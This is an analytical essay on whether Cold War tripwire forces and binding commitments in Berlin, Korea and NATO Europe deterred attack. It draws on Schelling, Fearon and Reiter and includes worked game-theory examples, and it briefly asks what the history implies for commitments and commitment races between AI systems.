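# Tripwire Forces and Extended Deterrence: Did Binding Commitments Keep the Cold War Peace?

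## Tripwire forces, nuclear guarantees and the question they raise

A tripwire force is a body of troops too small to stop an attack or delay it much. A government puts it in the path of a possible invader because it expects that losing those soldiers would bring the whole country into the war, and wants the invader to expect the same. The United States and its allies relied on this idea for much of the Cold War. They kept a garrison in West Berlin that could not have held the city. American troops stayed in South Korea after the war there ended, and the United States promised to use nuclear weapons, if need be, to defend the members of NATO, its alliance with Canada and Western Europe. No attack came in Berlin or NATO Europe, and Korea had no further invasion on the scale of the one in 1950.

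Political scientists disagree about whether these commitments kept the Cold War peace. Their disagreement bears on the broader question of whether it is wise to give up one's freedom to choose before a crisis begins.

### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The Soviet Union had good reason not to bomb New York, for instance, because American bombers would have destroyed Soviet cities in return.

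Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally rather than on oneself, as when the United States threatened war if the Soviet Union invaded France. This is harder because others mostly take for granted that a country will defend its own territory, but they need convincing that it would fight a terrible war for someone else's. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) remarked that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, whereas he had heard French people doubt that American troops would defend France.

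Deterrence needs credibility, which is how likely the other side thinks it is that a government will carry out a threat or promise. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American statesman Averell Harriman in 1959 that the generals' talk of holding Berlin by force was bluff, he was denying that the American threat was credible. Since credibility depends on what the other side believes, a sincere threat can fail and a bluff can succeed.

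A tripwire force is meant to make a commitment credible, and the Western garrison in Berlin is the standard example. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, the political scientists Reiter and Poast (2021) define it as a force too small to shift the local balance of forces enough to stop an attack or significantly slow it. The local balance of forces is the relative strength of the forces that could fight at the place of attack before reinforcements arrive. A few thousand soldiers are therefore a tripwire against an army group but might be a serious defence against a weak neighbour. In a shorter essay for general readers, *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Poast and Reiter (2021) describe the idea more harshly as a promise of "peace through body bags".

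A binding commitment is an arrangement that makes it impossible, or very damaging, to break a promise later. Schelling gives the example of a Norwegian directive of 1949, which required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Binding comes in degrees. A president's speech binds a little, because breaking one's word in public is embarrassing, and a treaty usually binds somewhat more. The Norwegian directive was close to fully binding, though an officer could still have disobeyed it.

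### West Berlin, South Korea and NATO Europe

After the Second World War the victorious powers divided Germany into occupation zones and its capital, Berlin, into sectors, although the city lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Plans for the joint occupation dated from November 1944, according to the CIA history *When I go to sleep at night, I try not to think about Berlin*, and the arrangement left the Western powers dependent on the Soviet Union for access to their sectors. By 1961 the American, British and French sectors, together known as West Berlin, had more than two million inhabitants. They lived 110 miles inside East Germany, a communist state under Soviet control, and were surrounded by Soviet troops.

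The CIA's *Berlin Handbook* (1961) listed 6,500 American, 2,900 British and 1,700 French soldiers in West Berlin that December, a total of 11,100 (Schelling's round figure was 12,000). The West Berlin police had nearly 16,000 more men, about two-thirds of them in units that could have helped to defend the city. The agency's analysts thought that Soviet and East German forces could easily overwhelm them all if they drew on forces elsewhere in East Germany. An attack would therefore probably have taken the city, and soldiers from three NATO countries would have died. Kennedy (1961) had told Americans in July, in his televised *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, that NATO would regard an attack on West Berlin as an attack on all its members.

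The Soviet Union could put pressure on West Berlin without attacking it, as it had in 1948 and 1949 by blocking the land routes until a Western airlift defeated the blockade. According to the army historian Donald Carter, in *The U.S. Military Response to the 1960-1962 Berlin Crisis*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff expected in 1961 that any new move would also begin on those routes. They warned Kennedy that the allies had the strength for only limited probes along the road to the city. If superior forces turned a probe back, he would have to choose between humiliation and starting a nuclear war.

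Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945, when Soviet troops took the Japanese surrender north of the 38th parallel and American troops took it to the south. Two hostile states formed, one on each side of the line. A sizable American force was still in the South in 1949, but Washington then withdrew most of it, and in June 1950 North Korea invaded with Stalin's approval. The United States had made no clear promise to fight. Schelling, who studied how Washington made its decision, thought nobody could have confidently predicted it in May 1950. The United States did fight, China intervened on the North's side, and an armistice in 1953 left the front near where it had started. American troops stayed under a mutual defence treaty. The likely attacker was North Korea, backed by the Soviet Union and China. A second invasion would have threatened Seoul, the Southern capital, about thirty miles from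 the armistice line, and would have meant war with the United States as well as the South.

NATO was a much larger commitment. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the United States, Canada and ten European countries agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. West Germany, where an invasion would most likely have begun, joined in 1955. That same year, the Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact with its Eastern European allies. By the end of 1961, the CIA counted about 769,000 allied troops in West Germany, of whom 271,700 were American.

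Carter relates that General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, stressed to Kennedy in 1961 that Soviet tanks, aircraft and men overwhelmingly outnumbered his own. Nuclear weapons were meant to make up the difference. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had introduced the doctrine of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would decide for itself when, where and on what scale to answer aggression. According to Schelling, when an American administration asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued explicitly that the troops were there to leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States. Such an attack would have meant a land war across Germany and perhaps a nuclear war. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, keeping the promise to defend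 Europe also meant putting those cities at risk, so people kept asking whether an American president would keep it.

### The dispute

People draw opposite lessons from military history about binding commitments. Some conclude that early, rigid commitments turn crises into wars. Their usual example is 1914, when alliances and mobilisation plans helped spread a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia across Europe. Others conclude that Cold War commitments prevented wars, because an enemy who knows that the defender cannot stay out has little to gain by testing the commitment. For this reason, Schelling thought the soldiers in Berlin could "apparently hold the entire Red Army at bay". *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, extends the claim to deterrence without nuclear weapons. It argues that sending even a small force makes backing down later more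 damaging for the government that sent it, and that this effect depends on nationalism.

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast support stationing troops abroad but doubt that tripwire forces deter attacks. They expect an aggressor to worry about foreign troops who can prevent a quick victory, and much less about troops who can only die. Their concern is the fait accompli, in which an attacker seizes its objective so fast that the defender must choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. They advise governments that "more is better" when stationing troops abroad.

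Stationing more soldiers in one place leaves fewer for other places. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) describe a trade-off between freedom of action and success at deterrence. Forces on an ally's own soil show that the promise is serious. Forces nearby can still intervene in a crisis, but they leave more doubt about whether they will. On this account, making a promise credible requires giving up some flexibility, and the two readings of history differ over whether the added credibility is worth that loss.

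People who study bargaining between AI systems care which reading is right because such systems might be able to make very binding commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, raises the possibility that AIs could do this by, for example, deploying subagents whose instructions others can audit. That ability could open new ways to cooperate, or it could produce a commitment race in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before seeing what the other did.

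### The argument for binding commitments

The argument from the Cold War has five premises. Its conclusion is that early, binding commitments that the other side can count on may keep the peace between AI systems, as they did between the two blocs. The conclusion needs all five premises, but the failure of some would weaken the argument much less than the failure of others.

1. The commitments really removed choice. After an attack an American president would have had no way to stay out of the war, or only ways so costly that no one in Moscow or Pyongyang would have counted on them. This is a claim about degree. A president could have ordered the Berlin garrison to surrender and then opened talks, and the premise is that the price of doing so, at home and among allies, would have been prohibitive.

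2. An attack would otherwise have been likely. Successful deterrence looks the same from outside as an enemy with no wish to attack, since in both cases nothing happens. The evidence that matters most is therefore what Soviet and North Korean leaders wanted and planned, so far as their own records reveal it. If they had no attack in mind, the commitments may have been harmless, and may have reassured allies, but they did not prevent a war.

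3. The removal of choice, and not local strength or a general fear of nuclear war, did the deterring. These are hard to pull apart because governments tended to supply them together. In the address in which he renewed the pledge to Berlin, Kennedy also asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces and an army of about a million men, up from 875,000, because he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". Suppose that a Soviet leader heard this and decided to be careful. He might have concluded that the Americans were bound to fight. He might equally have noticed that they would soon be better able to fight in Europe, or have felt that any shooting between nuclear powers could get out of hand, whatever anyone had promised. Only the first of these thoughts supports the case for binding oneself.

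4. The peace was worth the risk run. A commitment that leaves no choice after a real attack may also leave none after a false alarm or a border clash that nobody planned, and in Europe the result could have been nuclear war. Forty quiet years are weaker evidence about the size of that risk than they may seem. If the arrangements had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war every year (a figure chosen purely for illustration), the chance of getting through forty years without one would still have been 0.99 to the fortieth power, or about two in three. Someone can accept that the commitments deterred an attack and still think them a bad bet.

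5. AI bargaining resembles these cases in the respects that matter. In Berlin the Western powers were guarding a line that already existed, and what they wanted from the Soviet Union was mainly that it leave the city and its access routes alone. They also wanted it to see their commitment. American commanders sometimes went out of their way to let the Soviets know exactly what the garrison was practising, Carter writes, and the East Germans put up an observation tower to get a better view. Two AI systems that are dividing something new between them may have no existing line to guard. Each may be demanding a share, and each may learn of the other's commitment only after making its own. The premise is that the lesson of the Cold War survives these differences.

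## How giving up choice can make a threat believable

A threat to fight a ruinous war for an ally is hard to believe because, once the attack has come, the defender would lose less by yielding than by fighting. The attacker can foresee this, and if it expects the defender to yield, it attacks. The defender then suffers a loss that a believable threat would have prevented.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) explains why the United States had great difficulty after 1945 making its promises to defend allies believable. No world government could hold Washington to them, and American voters would not support a peacetime army large enough to match those of the Soviet Union and China. Repeating the promises more forcefully would have helped little, because an adversary can dismiss words alone as what *The Truth About Tripwires* calls "cheap talk".

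Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat believable by giving up its ability to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years working on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, and kept seeing the idea at work in negotiations over aid and defence.

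### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants territory belonging to the defender's ally. The table shows what each side gains or loses, in arbitrary units, compared with no attack.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | +10 | −10 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | −90 | −100 |

Let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will fight. The attacker's average gain from attacking is then 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 0.1. An attacker who sees a 5 per cent chance of a fight expects to gain 5 and attacks, while one who sees a 20 per cent chance expects to lose 10 and does not. A little over one chance in ten is therefore enough to deter an attacker, even if it thinks a fight is unlikely.

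Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, derived the smallest chance of war that will deter an attacker. It is 1/(1 + X), where the attacker's gain counts as 1 and its loss in a war as X. In the example, X is 9, so the smallest chance is one in ten. If the attacker would lose 990 in the war instead of 90, X would be 99, and one chance in a hundred would be enough. Even a doubtful promise to use nuclear weapons might therefore have protected Europe.

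The defender loses 10 by yielding and 100 by fighting, so if it waits for the attack and then does what is best for itself, it will always yield. An attacker who knows these figures sets p at zero. The defender will fight only if yielding carries an added penalty of more than 90. With a penalty of 91, it would lose 101 by yielding, so fighting becomes the better choice. An attacker who knows about the penalty won't attack, so by making yielding worse for itself, the defender ends up with 0 instead of −10.

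### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats of mutual ruin from ordinary threats. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be describing what they would want to do anyway. But nobody who threatens mutual ruin wants to carry out the threat, either before the other side acts or after. They still have a reason to bind themselves beforehand, because the more certain it is that they would carry out the threat, the less likely they are to have to.

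His example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then signs an enforceable contract with a third person, betting $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer can show the seller the contract instead of bluffing, and he wins unless the seller has already bound himself to a higher price.

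Schelling also saw that the seller might defeat this tactic by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller does not know about the bet or does not understand it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Governments face both dangers, because they can sometimes talk their way out of a commitment and foreign leaders sometimes misread one.

In *The Art of Commitment* Schelling applied the idea to American defence policy. The Department of Defense had made it a principle to have plenty of options, much as Kennedy had asked for "a wider choice" over Berlin. Schelling agreed with this principle, but thought the opposite one was good too, because "certain options are an embarrassment". If Soviet leaders could see a comfortable way for the Americans to stay out of a war, they would expect the Americans to take it.

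One way to convince an opponent that you won't back down is to seem mad. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the London police leave a chemist alone because they believe he would blow himself up with the explosive in his pocket if they tried to arrest him. Schelling doubted that a government that has to look responsible could rely on such a reputation for long. It needs arrangements that make its threats believable even with calm people in charge.

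### Troops who can die

One way to give up choice is to station soldiers in the path of an attack. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 allied ones, could do in Berlin, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He added that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there", because they represented the pride and reputation of the American government. In his 1956 essay, he borrowed an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann and compared the garrison to the plate-glass window of a jeweller's shop, which anyone can break but not without making a noise.

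In the worked example, a tripwire is meant to make giving in worse for the government that sent the troops. The deaths alone do not achieve this, because soldiers who die in the first hours are dead whether their government then fights or gives in. Giving in after they have died must also bring additional anger, disgrace and distrust that total more than 90. That is a high threshold, and it is one reason to take seriously Reiter and Poast's doubts about forces that can do little except die.

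The attacker's uncertainty helps the defender, however. Nobody in Moscow could have known exactly how much yielding would hurt an American president. Suppose the attacker thinks the added penalty for yielding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120. It then sees a one-in-four chance that the penalty exceeds 90 and the defender fights, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker thinks the range stops at 95, it sees only about a 5 per cent chance of a fight, and it attacks. So a tripwire can deter without making war certain, but it can fail if it makes war only a little more likely.

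Troops may also determine which side has to make the last decision before a war. Schelling borrowed the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law. It holds a party responsible for a collision if that party could still have prevented it when the other no longer could. Schelling argued that when both sides dread a collision, the side that leaves this chance to its opponent often has the advantage. The Greek commander Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that only the enemy could withdraw. Chiang Kai-shek did much the same after his Nationalist government had fled from mainland China to Taiwan. He moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island he still held, from which he could hardly have evacuated them under fire.

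A government with strong conventional forces can also leave its opponent the last chance to avoid nuclear war. In 1957, three years after introducing massive retaliation, Dulles wrote that allied forces might soon be able to stop a full-scale conventional attack. An aggressor would then have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself. Schelling rightly cites this as a case of the same principle, though here the attacker faces the decision because it cannot win locally.

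A commitment also needs clear limits. West Berlin was a clearly defined area with Western soldiers in it, and Schelling thought the commitment to it was credible because the West could not escape it. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down. An adversary can also advance in small steps, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". For example, it might stop a convoy and call it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody does, it treats the incident as a precedent and goes a little further. A tripwire protects much less against this than against an invasion, because no single step seems worth a war.

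### Staking a reputation

A government can also make backing down more damaging to itself by staking its reputation on a promise. In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution on the defence of Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. Schelling saw the resolution and the accompanying agreement with Chiang as a ceremony meant mainly for the Chinese and Soviets. He paraphrased the American message to them as "We hereby oblige ourselves."

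Such a ceremony has force because breaking one promise makes the others less believable. If the Soviet Union had frightened the Americans out of Berlin, its leaders would have had less reason to believe American promises elsewhere. In the example, the ally is worth only 10 to the defender. But if yielding also meant losing ten other allies of the same value, the defender would lose another 100, and so would fight.

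A state can stake its reputation on only so many places, though, and it may become bound to defend one it would rather give up. Schelling thought Congress would weaken its promises if it passed a resolution for every small place it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone. By his account, the United States might have preferred Quemoy to fall in 1949, but by 1958 it could not abandon the island without seeming to retreat, and Chinese pressure made abandoning it harder.

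A government also stakes its reputation when it signs a treaty. In the 1956 essay, Schelling suggested seeing a defence treaty between a strong state and a weak one as a way of "surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice". But a government can later reinterpret a treaty or break it. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that the purpose of a tripwire was to implicate outside nuclear powers in the defence of an ally by something stronger than a treaty. A government has less room to reinterpret its promise once its soldiers are under fire.

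### A risk that nobody fully controls

Troops and reputation are supposed to ensure that the defender would choose to fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a threat that does not depend on that choice. Once the armies of two nuclear powers are fighting, a false alarm or a misreading of the other side's intentions could turn a local fight into a general war. This risk gives an attacker reason to hold back even if it is sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin.

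A threat that the defender might fight is believable only if the outcome is at least partly outside the defender's control. In Schelling's wording, the threat has an element of "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." If the defender in the example simply announced an 11 per cent chance that it would fight, it would still do better not to fight when the attack came. The attacker knows this, so the announcement would change nothing.

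Schelling therefore redescribed the tripwire in Europe as a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war rises as the enemy moves from one to the next. A single wire would either set off a general war or fail altogether. He notes that Snyder had stressed a similar point about limited war in 1959. The chance mechanism is the best answer to the objection that nobody would destroy the world for half a city, because on this view a general war can start without anyone deciding to start it.

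If deterrence fails, the defender also loses less on average when it has threatened a risk of war than when it has threatened certain war. Schelling allowed for some chance that the attack will come anyway, perhaps because the attacker did not understand the commitment or wanted the territory more than the defender supposed. Without a commitment, the defender in the example loses 10. If it has bound itself to certain war, it loses 100 if attacked, so the commitment is worth making only if the chance of an attack is below 10 per cent. If it has arranged a one-in-ten risk of war, it loses 19 on average if attacked (one chance in ten of losing 100, and nine in ten of losing 10), so the commitment is worth making if the chance of an attack is below about 53 per cent.

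The best threat in this model is therefore the smallest one that deters. This is an argument against the most rigid commitments, even though Schelling is best known for recommending commitment. The argument assumes that a bigger threat would not deter any more attackers. Schelling called that assumption "somewhat special", and where it fails, the defender may want a margin of safety.

The defender's arrangements may also start a war when nobody has attacked. Schelling remarks that a dog that threatens to bite trespassers may also bite some people who are not trespassing. If the chance of accidental war is 2 per cent, the defender's expected loss is 2, which is still better than losing 10. If the same chance recurs every year, however, the cumulative expected loss passes 10 in the sixth year.

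### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling's remedies all work by changing what happens if the defender gives way. A government can also try to impress an adversary simply by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) models both methods. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a penalty, such as punishment by their own voters, that they will suffer only if they break their word. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example to mobilise troops, and cannot get it back whatever happens later.

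Suppose the defender in the table spends 20 on a new base with no military effect. If an attack comes, yielding now leaves it 30 worse off and fighting leaves it 120 worse off. The gap is still 90, so it still yields. The spending can deter only through what the attacker learns from it. Suppose the attacker cannot tell whether it faces this defender or a more devoted one, which would lose 110 by yielding and 100 by fighting, and so would fight. The defender in the table gains at most 10 by preventing an attack, so it would never spend 20 to do so. The devoted defender would, because it otherwise expects to fight and lose 100. An attacker that sees the base can therefore conclude that it faces the devoted defender.

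The less devoted defender can also tie its hands. It accepts a penalty of 91 for yielding, loses nothing if no attack comes, and fights if one does.

Fearon solved his models for their equilibria, the situations in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In these equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send it and then fail to respond to a challenge. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. The example suggests why. A defender who sank 20 has lost it even if peace holds, while one who tied its hands has lost nothing. But if the attack comes anyway, the defender with tied hands has to fight a war that it would otherwise have avoided by yielding.

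This result is about how leaders fare overall, not about what prevents the most attacks. Fearon also considers it a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every historical case.

Stationed troops have some of both effects. Their pay and barracks are sunk costs. The harm their government would suffer if it abandoned them under attack is a cost of backing down, so Reiter lists tripwires among the tools for tying hands, though he argues that in practice states avoid tying their hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, adds that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because extra forces raise the chance of winning and so make fighting more attractive. In the example, reinforcements that cut the cost of fighting from 100 to 60 would reduce the gap that reputation has to cover from 90 to 50. In Slantchev's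 model, bluffing becomes possible again when a move has both effects.

The Berlin garrison could hardly have raised the chance of winning a war, so if it bound the United States to fight, it did so because abandoning the garrison would have been damaging. The allied army in West Germany was large enough to affect the fighting as well.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often muddled. A commitment changes what a government will do later, whereas a signal only reveals what it was going to do anyway. This matters a great deal for the argument from the Cold War, because if American soldiers in Europe merely showed Moscow that the United States already meant to fight, their success would be evidence for making intentions clear, not for giving up choice. Schelling thought the case for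 sending the divisions was probably about binding, because with that many soldiers in the path of the Soviet army, the United States could not have stayed out of a war even if it had wanted to.

### Resisting a change and demanding one

A garrison that commits its country to fight if someone crosses a line protects the status quo. Schelling reserved the word "deterrence" for such threats and coined "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, such as by withdrawing from a place they already hold.

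Once a garrison is in position, deterrence requires nothing further unless the other side moves. Compellence, which means forcing the other side to act, needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can always promise to comply tomorrow. The side making the demand often has to start doing harm to be believed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a driver threatens to crash unless the armed hitchhiker in his car throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car speeds up, which puts both men in danger before he has had time to obey.

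Demands are also harder to understand. It was clear what the garrison in West Berlin would resist. Schelling observes that if it had marched into East Berlin to make the Soviet forces give way, it would not have been obvious how far they had to yield. They might also have feared that one concession would lead to another demand. Obeying a demand also looks like submission, which makes it harder to do, whereas a country that refrains from attacking can say that it never meant to attack.

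Binding oneself to a demand is more dangerous than binding oneself to resist, because a government that has done so must carry out its threat if the other side does nothing. Hesitation or confusion in the other government is then enough to start a conflict, whereas a government bound to resist has to act only if the other side moves first.

The American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 is a hard case for both distinctions. The Soviet Union had put missiles on the island despite American warnings, and Kennedy demanded their removal. Yet the navy only drew a line at sea and waited there. The blockade was a deterrent to the Soviet ships still on their way, which could avoid a clash by turning round. It could not by itself remove the missiles already in Cuba. The useful test is what the other side had to do to comply. The ships only had to stop coming, but the Soviet Union had to dismantle the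 missiles and take them home in public view.

Only part of the blockade bound the United States. The fuel and wages cost the same whether or not the navy ever stopped a ship, so that expense could only inform the Soviet Union. The public declaration, with a fleet at sea to enforce it, made backing down harder. The navy could still have let a Soviet ship pass, but Schelling judged that avoiding an encounter had become "virtually out of the question" diplomatically.

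## How much choice the Cold War commitments really removed

The treaties themselves left the United States a good deal of choice. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the members agree that an armed attack on one of them is an attack on them all. Each member must then "forthwith" take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", but it decides for itself what is necessary. A government that sent ammunition and field hospitals but no soldiers could have argued that it had met its obligation.

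In the Brussels Treaty of 1948, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg promised one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power", and they had hoped for the same promise from the United States. The Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, would not have approved it. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and an automatic obligation would in effect have handed that power to whoever attacked France or Norway, or to an ally reckless enough to provoke an attack. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War partly because of a similar worry.

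Secretary of State Dean Acheson therefore settled the wording with leading senators as well as the allies. The mention of armed force reassured the Europeans, and the phrase "as it deems necessary" reassured the Senate. Under Article 11, members also carry out the treaty according to their own "constitutional processes". Acheson told Americans in March 1949 that an attack on an ally would not automatically put their country at war. The Senate approved the treaty in July by 82 votes to 13.

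The 1953 treaty with South Korea is looser still. If either country suffers an armed attack in the Pacific area, the other will "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The clause does not mention armed force or define an attack on one country as an attack on both. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had opposed the armistice and talked of marching north. With him in mind, the Senate put on record when it approved the treaty that the United States had to help only against an attack from outside. The treaty also allows the United States to station troops in South Korea but does not require it to keep them there, and either country can end the treaty with a year's notice.

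West Berlin's position was odder because in 1949 it was not the territory of any member. The treaty covered it only through the Western garrison, since Article 6 protected "the occupation forces of any Party in Europe". An attack on the city would therefore have counted as an attack on the alliance only if it was also an attack on those troops. In 1954 the three Western powers closed this gap by declaring that they would treat any attack on Berlin as an attack on themselves. Even so, each ally would have chosen its own response under Article 5.

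In law, then, the first premise fails, because no treaty obliged the United States to go to war for Berlin, Bonn or Seoul. But treaty obligations have not reliably determined whether governments fight. France had made a firmer promise to its ally Czechoslovakia and still abandoned it to Germany in 1938, while the United States fought in Korea in 1950 though no treaty required it. The premise was mainly about how much a government would lose by staying out of a war, and a treaty's wording can reduce that loss without making it small.

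### Reiter's case that governments keep a way out

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that governments keep this freedom on purpose, both when they deploy troops and when they sign treaties. A leader who ties his hands may have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, one he badly wanted to avoid. Since a nuclear war could destroy the country, leaders usually decide that the extra credibility is not worth the risk. They prefer to sink costs, which can show resolve without forcing them to fight. Reiter argues that they refuse to let computers decide whether to start a war for the same reason.

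Reiter's evidence on alliances begins with the treaty texts. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language, which lets a member argue that it can stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. American negotiators created this flexibility in several ways, such as limiting a treaty to one region or letting each member choose its response. Once he allows for such language, Reiter finds no clear violation of any of these treaties. He then examines three American alliances in detail: NATO, the treaty with Taiwan, and the Manila Pact of 1954, which covered South-East Asia.

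The absence of violations is hard to interpret. If a commitment is worded loosely enough to excuse almost anything, hardly any conduct counts as a breach, and the record then has no case that shows the consequences of one. An American president who let the Soviet army take West Germany might have had a sound legal defence and still have lost every other ally within a year.

Reiter accepts that governments sometimes want to bind themselves more tightly than a treaty does. He writes that they do this through public statements about how they understand their obligations, but word them carefully to keep as much freedom as they can. Kennedy's broadcast of July 1961 fits this description fairly well. He publicly committed the United States to West Berlin, which would have made a retreat humiliating, but he did not say what he would do if the Soviet Union moved against the city, and he asked for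 more military options in the same speech.

Reiter claims that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to tie their own hands. He thinks they had other goals, and that the Berlin garrison did not have the purpose Schelling gave it. The garrison's origin supports him. American soldiers arrived in Berlin in 1945 to occupy a defeated enemy's capital, when the Soviet Union was still formally an ally, so nobody can have sent them there to die in a Soviet attack. Kennedy's decision to send another 1,500 men down the motorway to Berlin in August 1961, a week after the border closed, is harder to reconcile with Reiter's claim. The reinforcements could not have changed the outcome of a battle for the city, but they raised the morale of West Berliners, who badly needed it, and a president could have wanted that without wanting a tripwire.

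For the much larger army in West Germany, Reiter's claim seems to conflict with Schelling's recollection that an administration had told Congress the divisions were there to make American involvement automatic. The two can be partly reconciled. Officials defending a deployment before Congress pick the arguments they expect to work, which need not be the president's reasons for ordering it. Reiter is also writing about small contingents, and by 1961 the United States had more than a quarter of a million troops in West Germany, too many to be a tripwire on the usual definition. But a force does not have to be weak to tie its government's hands. So Reiter may be right that no president set out to build a tripwire in Germany, but the United States may still have bound itself there.

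He limits his argument more carefully than some summaries of it do. He writes that states do tie their hands, but only in narrow circumstances and as little as they think necessary, which is close to Schelling's own advice that the best threat is the smallest one that deters. On his account, leaders avoid some ways of tying their hands precisely because these would work and leave them unable to back out. He is more sceptical about tripwires, since he thinks adversaries often doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would set off a demand for revenge. This creates some tension in the argument. If a small garrison does not bind anyone, a president who wants to stay free has no reason to avoid sending one, and sending one is little evidence of how he felt about being bound.

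Reiter (2025) takes a stronger tone by the end of the book, asking in *Conclusions* why Schelling's ideas have lasted for decades if they "lack even anecdotal empirical support". The Vietnam War seems to provide at least anecdotal support. Reiter reports that in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson believed an alliance, the Manila Pact, bound the United States to defend South Vietnam, but treats this as an outlier. South Vietnam had not signed the pact, whose key clause is nearly the same as the one in the Korean treaty. According to Reiter, Johnson understood that the pact offered many ways to justify staying out, and he and other presidents used that flexibility to avoid several other conflicts in the region. Johnson still went to war in Vietnam, where 58,000 Americans died. Reiter is probably right that this case was unusual, but it is a reason to be wary of judging a government's freedom by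 the text of its treaties.

Early reviewers liked Reiter's book. His publisher quotes a recommendation from C. W. Herrick in the library journal *Choice*. In the *Journal of Peace Research*, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch called the book a forceful reminder to test theories against data as well as ask whether they are compelling. He added that it should be a red flag if scholars cannot find clear cases of publics punishing leaders for breaking a commitment and not escalating. But a lack of such cases is weaker evidence against a fear of punishment than it may seem, because leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will either avoid making the threat or carry it out. The leaders who do back down will mostly be those who expected to get away with it, so few punishments would appear in the record even if the fear were strong.

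Scholars also still disagree about how often alliances pull states into wars they would rather avoid. According to *Dangerous Allies* (2025), some of the most authoritative research has found this to be extremely rare, while other scholars think their colleagues dismissed the danger too soon.

### Soldiers who are already there

Defenders of the tripwire can fairly reply to much of this that a president's reasons for sending troops matter less than the position the troops put his successors in. Schelling said of Berlin that there was "no graceful way out" if the Americans wanted their troops to yield ground, and his argument did not depend on why the troops had been sent.

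Eisenhower's experience supports the reply up to a point. He wanted to bring American forces home from Europe and leave its defence mainly to the Europeans. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of why he failed, quotes his complaint that the United States had taken on "a greater position of responsibility than was necessary". The study rejects the popular explanations that the allies were too poor to defend themselves or preferred to save money at America's expense. It attributes the failure in large part to West Germany's vulnerability. If the Americans had begun handing over the defence of Europe, the Soviet Union might have attacked before the Germans were strong enough to resist. Allies who understood this danger did what they could to obstruct the handover, and American troops stayed in Europe.

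A president who disliked the commitment could not end it without consequences he was unwilling to accept. This bound him to some extent, but only in deciding whether to bring troops home in peacetime. A government can find withdrawal very awkward in peacetime and still decide, once an invasion has begun, to negotiate rather than lose its own cities.

Scholars dispute how awkward withdrawal was. Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019) challenge the view, common among scholars of international institutions, that NATO tied American power down in Europe from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. They think the possibility of an American exit hung over the alliance in these years. Dulles used that possibility in December 1953, when he warned the Europeans that the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy if they failed to create a joint army. The French parliament rejected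 the joint army the following August and the American troops remained, which suggests that the threat to leave was partly a bluff. But Washington could not have made the threat if everyone had regarded the commitment as irreversible.

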